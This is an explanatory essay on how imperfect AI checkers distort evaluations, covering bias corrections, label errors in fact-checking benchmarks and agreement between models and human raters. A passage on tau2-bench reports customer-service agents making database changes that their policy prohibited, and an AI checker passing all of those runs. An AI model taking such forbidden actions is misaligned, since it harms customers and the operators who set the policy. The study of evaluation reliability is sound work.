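Developers also use AI checkers to grade other systems, and an imperfect checker distorts those grades. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI checkers.

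The correction uses two properties of the checker. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The checker accepts some answers rightly and others by mistake, so

share accepted = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

where "accuracy" is that of the system under test. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, rearranging this equation gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

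accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the example of a checker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a system gets half its answers right, the checker accepts 0.45 + 0.15 = 60 percent of them. The correction gives 0.30 / 0.60, which recovers the true 50 percent. Without it, the checker's acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of any system less than 75 percent accurate and understates it for any system above that. A system that is 90 percent accurate would appear to be 84 percent accurate.

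To estimate sensitivity and specificity, developers need people to judge a sample of the same answers. With a sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the estimate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, however many answers the checker graded. If those 200 answers were a random sample, the human verdicts alone would give a margin of about seven points. Here the correction would remove the checker's bias but give a less precise estimate than ignoring the checker. Lee, Zeng and colleagues identify conditions under which the correction beats human verdicts alone. The correction also remains valid when the system's share of correct answers differs from the share in the human-judged sample, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

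A checker's error rates may not stay constant across the items it judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and they list the assumption that both rates were constant across all of them as a limitation. Small changes in specificity matter when similar pairs are rare. If the model called 10 percent of a set of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1 percent, but with a specificity of 0.95 it would be 6.1 percent.

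Comparing two systems is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the assumptions behind a correction may hold better for one system than for the other. A checker that is more lenient toward one system's style could then make two equally good systems appear different, even after the correction.

The correction also treats the human verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that raters either agree or have settled their disagreements, and they treat the result as the ground truth. The corrected number therefore estimates how many answers people would accept, and the formula cannot detect any that they accept wrongly.

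### How many human labels a checker can save

Developers want AI checkers to replace expensive human labels. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. The checker grades many answers, people label a small random sample, and the average difference between the two sets of grades on that sample corrects the checker's overall average. This removes the checker's bias, but a small sample leaves the size of the correction uncertain.

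Dorner and colleagues calculated that any unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the checker's grades and the correct ones. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the checker's grades are right no more often than the system's answers are, so the factor is at most two. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels without the checker would still need at least 500 with it, even if it graded a million answers.

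An example shows why the saving is so small. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a checker grades both right and wrong answers with 90 percent accuracy. The checker rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how many answers are wrong. Here ρ² is about 0.39, and the developer would still need about 610 of the 1,000 labels.

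In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving was usually less than the maximum. They tested checkers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses. With simple right-or-wrong grades, the factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the checker express its uncertainty as a probability helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for a system stronger than the checker.

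The limit applies when the checker is no better at grading than the system is at answering. If the checker makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum reduction in expert labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. On tasks where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, a checker could save far more labels. Dorner and colleagues note that the result also applies to people. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the system it grades, the crowd's labels can save at most half of the expert labels.

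These labels are still needed even when a checker's agreement with the correct grades is high. If a checker grades each of two systems with 95 percent accuracy, its mistakes could raise one system's score by five points and lower the other's by five. The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the systems' true scores differ by more than ten points, and leading models often differ by much less.

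### Whether imperfect labels can reveal a better checker

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show, without knowing the correct answers, that a model is more accurate than the average human rater. They calculate the highest accuracy the average rater could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have, then check whether the model's figure is higher.

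The calculation assumes that when one rater is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right too. If all the raters are equally accurate, their accuracy is then at most the square root of the rate at which two of them agree. With 82 percent agreement, the limit is 90.6 percent.

The model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the raters' combined labels. This assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to choose the correct label than any particular wrong one.

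Suppose three raters are each 90 percent accurate, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 97.2 percent of the time. A checker that is 95 percent accurate, with errors independent of theirs, would match the vote on about 92.5 percent of true/false claims. This is above 90.6 percent, so the method would correctly certify the checker as better than the average rater. Against a single rater's labels, the checker would score only 86 percent, too low for the method to certify it. Combining several raters' labels can therefore make it possible to detect that a checker is better than human raters.

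Xu and colleagues tested their method on artificial tasks with known answers. They then applied it to models that classify the sentiment of a text or decide whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that several were very probably superhuman if the assumptions held. But a checker that copied the majority's mistakes would also pass, with a score of 100 percent. It would violate the assumption about items with wrong labels, and no one could tell that from the score.

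Label errors therefore limit the score a checker can earn and what that score can prove, but not the checker's accuracy. Premise 3 is right about a test that provides only a score and an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but not if someone can find out which labels are wrong. Santhoshkumar compared seven AI models with the person who had listened to the 197 Tamil recordings, and found that all seven contradicted the listener on three recordings. After hearing those three again, Santhoshkumar concluded that the models had been right.

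## Wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked labels that models had rejected in 14 fact-checking benchmarks, much as Santhoshkumar did with three recordings. They concluded that about 7 percent of the labels in their collection were wrong and that another 9 percent belonged to ambiguous items. Competing checkers are often only two or three points apart on such benchmarks, so problems on this scale could change which one scores higher.

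### How annotators produce the labels

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the original sentence looked for evidence in Wikipedia and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

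Five people labeled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68. This is far higher than the 0.38 for Allen's professional fact-checkers, but the task was easier because each claim was about a single fact and the annotators had already set aside 6.6 percent of the claims as too vague, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered."

The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels, or 1.8 percent. They counted a label as wrong if it broke their guidelines, which sometimes require a surprising label. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but under the guidelines the correct label for "Shakira is Canadian" was "not enough information", because a person can have two nationalities and annotators were not supposed to use outside knowledge. A checker that answers "refuted" gets no credit, although the claim is false.

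*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. Another annotator saw only the questions and answers and chose a verdict independently. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round. One of the four labels, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

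When a second set of annotators relabeled 100 claims, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. The researchers prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels. That version gave 0.619, which implies that the annotators chose the same verdict for 0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 = 71 percent of the claims. Agreement on unselected claims would probably be lower, because the researchers had already discarded claims on which annotators kept disagreeing.

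### How researchers use these benchmarks now

Both benchmarks are still used, often to find out why a checker fails. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER's harder sequel, using evidence selected by the original annotators. The model matched the label on 65 percent of the 100 AVeriTeC claims. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 percent, because journalists mostly choose false claims to check. The model also changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when identical requests were repeated, so the paper does not treat a difference of up to four points as evidence that one method is better.

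In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest a threshold of about five points because of doubtful labels. When two of their annotators relabeled a sample of the systems' errors, kappa was only 0.55.

They also found that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Of two systems from AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, Sanctuary matched 70.9 percent of the labels and AIC CTU matched 60.6 percent. But AIC CTU led by 0.54 to 0.22 on the AVeriTeC score, which counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence.

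Human annotators would often fail this requirement. When two sets of people annotated the same claims, the similarity of their evidence averaged 0.22, below the cutoff of 0.25 that Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend. Many low scores came from annotators who reached the same verdict using different sources or wording. For the 2025 competition, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), the organizers replaced the original word-matching measure with one that uses a language model to assess the evidence, so an AI system now helps decide which AI fact-checker wins. AIC CTU won on the new measure, but on the old one it scored below three of the other four teams listed in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025).

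### Reviewing the labels that models reject

Each item in Seo and colleagues' collection pairs a document with a statement, and the checker has to decide whether the statement is "attributable" to the document. The researchers first used a model to remove statements that nobody could check without more context, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." This eliminated about 42 percent of the examples. After further filtering and balancing, they had 1,749 items, and they looked for bad labels in four steps:

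1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. On about 40 percent of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the label.
2. Three AI judges assessed the explanations for completeness, for whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and for whether each step was sound. The researchers kept the 344 items on which all three judges approved.
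3. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these items along with the model's explanation. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.
4. They re-examined conflicting answers and revised some of them.

If both reviewers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted the item as a model error. They classed the remaining items as ambiguous.

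| Result of the review | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |

The review found a clear answer for 185 of the disputed items, and the model was right on 117 (63 percent) of those 185. This is evidence against premise 3, that nobody can show a checker to be better than its labels.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4 percent of the items in the first round. They read the model's argument before deciding, and saw only arguments that the AI judges had rated convincing. All three judges were the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions, so their approval is weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

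Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, distinguish between asking a reviewer to approve an existing label and asking for a new one. If reviewers share a bias toward a wrong label, repeated approvals can keep raising a quality-control system's confidence in it. Under some conditions, a new label can expose the problem where another approval would not. Seo's reviewers approved or rejected a model's argument, and a stricter test would have had them label each item before seeing the argument.

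Some of the 117 errors may be differences in how much support a label of "attributable" requires. Most of the corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable". In one set of news summaries, for example, the number of items labeled "not attributable" fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Seo and colleagues told the models to accept a statement if the document strongly implied it, but the original annotators may have required more explicit support, as FEVER's guidelines did in the Shakira example.

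### Ambiguous items and the change in rankings

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by their main cause, although many had more than one.

| Ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document does not |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company's comment that a tweet "was a joke" may or may not be an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that a phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish ñ |
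| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

They put these items in a dataset called GRAYFACTS and the remaining items, with corrected labels, in another called CLEARFACTS. They then scored nine models by macro F1, which averages performance on the two labels, giving each equal weight regardless of how common it is. The table shows six of the nine models, with their rankings in brackets.

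| Checker | Before cleaning | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth after the cleaning. It had been 0.7 points ahead of o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, and ended up 4.2 points behind. The old ranking would have misled a developer who was deciding whether the small model was good enough.

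But the new ranking may be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck. Two of the four models that selected items for review, o3-mini and GPT-4o, come from OpenAI, as does o1, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more mistakes than others do. If o1 tends to reject the same labels as those two models, the reviewers would have had many chances to correct a label in its favor. They would never have seen a bad label that only MiniCheck rejected. Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the comparison to avoid bias, but this does not remove the bias toward models that resemble them.

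The share of reviewed labels that turn out to be wrong can depend heavily on which models trigger the review. *AtomCite* (2026) introduces a system for checking whether the cited pages of a document support a claim. Two people independently audited labels that conflicted with a system's output, without knowing which system it was. The label was wrong on 72.9 percent of the items where it conflicted with AtomCite's output, but on 2.3 percent of those where it conflicted only with the output of rival methods.

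On GRAYFACTS, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, lower than the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B and lower than the 33 to 50 that tossing a coin would give, depending on the mix of labels. Seo and colleagues suspect that such low scores arise because the original benchmarks had different conventions for ambiguous cases. The way they selected the items is a simpler explanation. An item could enter GRAYFACTS only if at least one of the four selecting models had disagreed with its label, and the scores measure agreement with those same labels. Any model whose judgments resemble those of the selecting models will therefore get a low score, however well it handles ambiguity.

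Comparing models with each other is more informative here because it does not use the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3 percent of the items in CLEARFACTS, but on only 69.2 percent of the ambiguous items in GRAYFACTS, which people also disagree about.

Seo and colleagues warn against assuming that 16 percent of the items in the original benchmarks are wrong or ambiguous, because they filtered out vague statements, balanced the labels and left most items without human review.

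### Labels with a date, approved sources and a merging rule

Recording what each label depends on can also prevent some disputes. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, did this for JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims taken from AI models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on social media. Each label applies on a stated date, because the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change. The evidence has to come from 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of government bodies, universities and newspapers. Three professional annotators judged each claim from the same set of up to ten pages, so none of their disagreements came from searching on different days or finding different sources.

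To validate the labels, two more people relabeled 50 claims using the passage behind the original judgment. Both matched the original label on 94 percent of the claims. With only 50 claims, the true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 98 percent. A new team that had to find the passage themselves would probably agree less often.

The three annotators did not always choose the same label, so Niwa and colleagues needed a rule for merging their verdicts. "Supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", because an annotator who chooses one of them normally has to cite a passage. If "supported" and "refuted" conflict, the majority wins. The rule ignores "unevaluable", a label for opinions and other statements that cannot be true or false, unless all three annotators chose it. Other common rules would give some of the same claims different labels:

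| The three verdicts | Niwa's rule | Majority vote | Keep only unanimous claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, not enough, not enough | Supported | Not enough | Discard |
| Refuted, not enough, not enough | Refuted | Not enough | Discard |
| Supported, unevaluable, unevaluable | Supported | Unevaluable | Discard |
| Supported, supported, refuted | Supported | Supported | Discard |
| Supported, refuted, not enough | Discussion | No majority | Discard |

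Niwa's rule is sensible if annotators sometimes overlook a passage. Suppose each of three annotators independently misses the decisive passage one time in five. All three will miss it on 0.8 percent of claims, but at least two will miss it on 10.4 percent, and a majority vote would get those claims wrong.

The rule works badly if annotators sometimes read too much into a passage. Suppose the pages do not settle a claim, but each annotator has a 5 percent chance of thinking they support it. At least one annotator will make this mistake 14.3 percent of the time, and one mistake is enough to produce a wrong label. At least two will make it only 0.7 percent of the time. Such mistakes could be common, because in AmbiFC, where annotators read identical passages, most of the splits were over whether the passage settled the claim. The rule decided 98 percent of the factuality labels without discussion,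 but that figure doesn't measure how often the annotators agreed.

The guidelines also make an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions such an announcement, annotators label the claim "supported", although they have no passage to cite. A checker that answers "not enough information" would be marked wrong, even though FEVER would count that answer as correct for the Shakira claim.

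### Mistakes that no model disputes

Labeling a claim for JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50 in total for three annotators, who spent around three minutes each. At that price, relabeling all of FEVER would cost about $1.4 million. Reviewing only the labels that differ from models' outputs is much cheaper, but it misses any mistake that the models and the labels share.

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 items and a checker disagrees with the label on 150 of them. Reviewers examine those 150 and side with the checker on 100. The checker's score rises from 85 to 95 percent:

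(850 + 100) / 1,000 = 95 percent

This calculation assumes that the checker was right on all 850 items where it agreed with the label, though nobody reviewed them. If the checker and the label were both wrong on 5 percent of these items, that is about 42 shared mistakes, and the checker's true accuracy is lower:

(850 × 0.95 + 100) / 1,000 = about 91 percent

A review like this can raise the checker's score but never lower it, because the checker had received no credit for any of the reviewed items. This probably explains some of the improvement in Seo's study, where all nine models' scores rose by 8 to 13 points.

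Seo and colleagues left 1,405 items without human review. For roughly 350 of these, a model's answer had differed from the label, but the AI judges had not unanimously approved its reasoning. Preliminary experiments had suggested that few of the unreviewed items were faulty, but each 1 percent that were faulty would add about 14 bad items to the total.

FEVER's organizers had used a similar method years earlier. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), annotators reviewed evidence that competing systems had found but the dataset lacked, and the organizers added it to the test set. Relevant sentences that neither the systems nor the original annotators had found remained missing.

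To estimate how many of the 850 undisputed items are mislabeled, people could relabel a random sample of 100 without seeing the existing labels. If they found no errors, the error rate among the 850 would probably be below 3 percent, and the checker's accuracy would then be at least about 92 percent.

### What a gap of two or three points can show

Suppose one checker scores 90 percent and another 87 percent on 1,000 true/false claims, and they give different verdicts on 100 of them. The first matches the label on 65 of those and the second on 35. A split this uneven would rarely arise from luck in which claims were chosen. But on a sample of only 100 claims, a three-point gap would be very weak evidence that one checker is better. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that if only one of two methods is right on each of ten claims, one method must lead by eight to rule out chance.

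If one checker leads another by 30 points on 1,000 claims, 15 wrong labels in the leader's favor could account for the gap, because correcting a label on which the two differ takes a point from one and gives it to the other. Those 15 labels are 1.5 percent of the total, less than the 1.8 percent that FEVER's researchers found to be wrong. The errors could favor the leader in this way if it was trained on labels from the same annotators.

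Comparing two checkers is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. When both give the same verdict, a wrong label doesn't change the gap between their scores. Researchers who want to know which checker is better therefore need to relabel only the 100 claims on which the two differ, which would cost about $750 at JSFactCheckBench's price. The annotators should not see the old labels or the checkers' reasoning, and they should be able to mark a claim as ambiguous so that it counts for neither checker.

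A reliable gap between models may still apply only to one kind of test. When Niwa and colleagues gave six models the exact passage that settled each claim, their macro F1 scores fell within a range of 0.08. When the models had to find the relevant material among several pages, the range was 0.25. Results also varied with the importance of the claims. Claude Sonnet 5 had slightly higher overall accuracy than the rest of the top four models, which were all within half a point of each other, but on claims that directly answered the user's question, it scored 67.0 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 70.7 percent.

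If a benchmark has enough claims, a published gap of two or three points can show that one checker matches the benchmark's labels more often under the benchmark's conditions. The gap is good evidence that this checker is more accurate only if it still scores higher after blind relabeling of the claims on which the two checkers differ.

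## AI checkers measured against human raters

An AI checker's score against human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how another person would score on the same items. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a typical test, in which fifteen models tried to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each of more than 6,000 claims had received. On the claims Lim studied, the Washington Post matched PolitiFact only 64 percent of the time, even with only five grades. A model that missed a third of PolitiFact's ratings might therefore agree with PolitiFact as often as another newsroom does.

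### Grok, Perplexity and professional fact-checkers

Between February and September 2025, people on X sent about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to a bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, both statistically significantly below the 64.0 percent rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that developers can query directly did better, and their shortfall from the human rate was not statistically significant.

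In *Fact-check?*, a later and larger version of the study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. This gap is smaller than in the earlier version. Sampling error could move either figure by several points, so the result does not show that Grok-3 is worse than a fact-checker.

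It does not show that Grok-3 is reliable either. If the fact-checkers used the three labels equally often, 59.3 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.39, and kappa is lower if they favored some labels. Grok-3 could also have agreed with them more often. A checker that always gave the majority verdict would match a fact-checker on 73 to 80 percent of these posts, by the same optimistic method that put the ceiling for Allen's articles at 80 percent.

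Grok and Perplexity often disagreed with each other too. Renault and colleagues found that, on posts both had rated, the two systems gave the same verdict 52.6 percent of the time and opposite verdicts (one true, one false) 13.6 percent of the time. In the remaining third of cases, one of them presumably gave an answer in between.

*Fact-check?* reports much higher agreement between the same two systems. The researchers took 600 of Grok's replies from early 2026, 200 each calling a post true, false or mixed. A Perplexity model then judged the posts without seeing Grok's replies.

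| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Perplexity: mixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 33 |

Perplexity agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. But these figures leave out the 200 posts that Grok called mixed and those that Perplexity called mixed or could not resolve. If "mixed or unresolved" counts as a third label, the two systems match on 324 of the 600 posts, or 54 percent. Weighting each verdict by how often Grok gives it raises this to about 61 percent. Most of the apparent improvement over the figures from Renault and colleagues therefore comes from dropping the middle label.

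*Fact-check?* gives a similar explanation and adds that the earlier study compared Grok with people, while this one compared it with another model, which may make the same mistakes as Grok.

The effect of the middle label is even clearer when the raters stay the same. To check how well Claude Haiku 4.5 could classify Grok's replies, two people sorted 100 of them into true, false, mixed and declined. They agreed on 84 percent of all the replies and on 99 percent of the 72 that both had called either true or false. The model agreed with each person on 74 percent of all the replies and on 96 to 97 percent of those that both called either true or false. It was nearly as good as a second person at telling true from false, but noticeably worse at recognizing a mixed answer.

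### Whether a model can replace one rater

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a formal way to compare a model with human raters. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and measures how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining raters. To pass, the model has to do as well as the people it would replace, within a margin that depends on the type of rater.

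The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduce a version without this requirement. With a panel of three, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three sets of labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
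4. Repeat many times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, alpha either rises or falls by less than a set margin.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 percent. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95, though some of that increase may be luck because the best method was chosen afterwards, giving each model five chances to pass. Results depended heavily on the dataset, so a model that can replace a human rater on one task may fail on another.

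The margin is a fraction of the disagreement among the human raters, measured as 1 minus alpha. By default, the margin allows disagreement to increase by up to 10 percent when the model is added. This seems fair, since nobody should expect a model to agree closely with people who disagree with each other, but it makes the test very easy when human agreement is low.

Suppose a model labels items at random, using each label as often as people do. Two of the three pairs of raters in the mixed panel then agree only at chance level, so alpha falls to a third of its previous value. If the human raters had an alpha of 0.60, it drops by 0.40, ten times the allowed 0.04. If they had an alpha of 0.10, it drops by only 0.07, which is within the allowed 0.09, so the random model passes if there are enough items.

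The same arithmetic gives the lowest agreement with people that a model needs for each level of human agreement:

| Agreement among the human raters (alpha) | Agreement with a human that the model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | none |

These requirements assume a very large sample, and a model tested on 100 items would need to do somewhat better. Random labeling passes whenever human alpha is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which rules that out. Even at 0.2, a model can pass with less than half the agreement that people reach with each other. At 0.39, the level among the experts who verified claims for *NewsBench*, passing is stronger evidence, but a model that is clearly worse than a human rater can still pass.

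Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots had abandoned a position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. They informally compared its judgments with those of two people on 30 responses. The two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.395, and GPT-4o's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguous labels, not a systematic failure of the AI checker. That may be right, but with only 30 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for the human kappa is roughly 0.06 to 0.73. The two people's agreement could be close to chance or fairly strong, so it is unclear how much GPT-4o's similar agreement with them shows about its reliability.

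High human agreement would not settle whether a model is accurate either, because a model can pass by repeating the raters' shared mistakes.

### Disputed grades for mathematical proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested AI checkers on 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems. A human expert had graded each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass. The checkers were given a correct solution alongside each attempt.

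Three inexpensive models, combined so that a proof passed only if all three passed it, matched the human decision on 87.9 percent of the proofs (kappa 0.725). Failing every proof would have matched it on 65.9 percent. On a sample of 200 proofs, two much more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched it on 85.5 percent and 84.0 percent, respectively. Grayzel had only one expert grade for each proof, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

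The three models and the human disagreed on 121 proofs. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the three models on 18.

| Original dispute | GPT-5.5 agrees with the checkers | GPT-5.5 agrees with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers pass, human fails | 10 | 15 |
| Checkers fail, human passes | 8 | 7 |

If GPT-5.5 were always right, about 58 of the 121 disputed human verdicts would be wrong. The checkers' accuracy would then be about 94 percent, assuming every undisputed verdict was correct. But there is little reason to trust GPT-5.5 that much. Coin tosses would often produce a split as even as 22 to 18, and GPT-5.5 may share some mistakes with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three checkers, because the same company made both.

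GPT-5.5's explanations are more informative than its tally. It typically accepted the outline of a proof and then based its verdict on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two competent graders could fully understand the mathematics and still apply different standards to such points. The scoring scale created other disputes. Of the 45 proofs that the checkers passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The checkers could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to either pass a nearly correct proof or give it at most 1.

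### Agents that change a customer's records

On tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, much of the disagreement is about events that the software recorded. AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy, and can change a database, for example by canceling a flight. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 runs in several ways:

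- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An AI checker, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- A simple rule looks up whether the task called for any change to the database, and whether one happened.

The AI checker gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2 percent of runs. It passed 92 percent of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark scored as failures.

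To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 runs without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and was right to change the database or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 runs and settled those cases in a meeting.

| Agreement | Request handled | Policy followed | Right decision on changes |
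|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 84.2% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Benchmark's scoring with the final labels | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule with the final labels | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| AI checker with the final labels | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Always answering "yes", with the final labels | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it describes the 120 runs as sampled, before the meeting, while the other rows are weighted to represent all 2,160. Still, on two of the three questions the AI checker did barely better than answering "yes" every time, and people did far better. Neither people nor automatic methods measured policy compliance well. The two people's kappa was only 0.31, even after they had discussed the criterion and judged the runs again, and no automatic method beat answering "yes" every time.

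The clearest failures were 11 runs in which the agent made a change that the policy prohibited. The AI checker passed all 11, even when it had the policy document. The simple rule caught all of them, but it used information the checker lacked about whether each task required a change.

Im also tried stronger checkers. The policy document made one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. Without the document, it passed 6 of the 11 prohibited changes. With the document, it passed none of them, but it failed 40 of the 55 runs that the two people considered correct in every respect.

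The benchmark's scoring also wrongly failed 9 of those 55 correct runs, but most of the disagreement in this study came from the AI checker. When Im dropped every label the two people had needed to discuss, the benchmark's scoring still clearly beat the checker on handling requests and changes to the database.

### Notes that people with different views accept

X has a different standard for deciding which corrections to show. In its Community Notes program, users write short notes on posts, and other users rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note appears under the post only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. A simplified form of the calculation is

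predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X's software chooses these numbers to fit the ratings as closely as possible. It isn't given raters' politics, but the viewpoint number turns out to follow the left-right divide. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters don't, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's score stays low. If both groups like it, the score has to rise. X displays notes whose score passes a threshold.

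Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too. They wrote an average of 11 percent of the notes rated helpful that December and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

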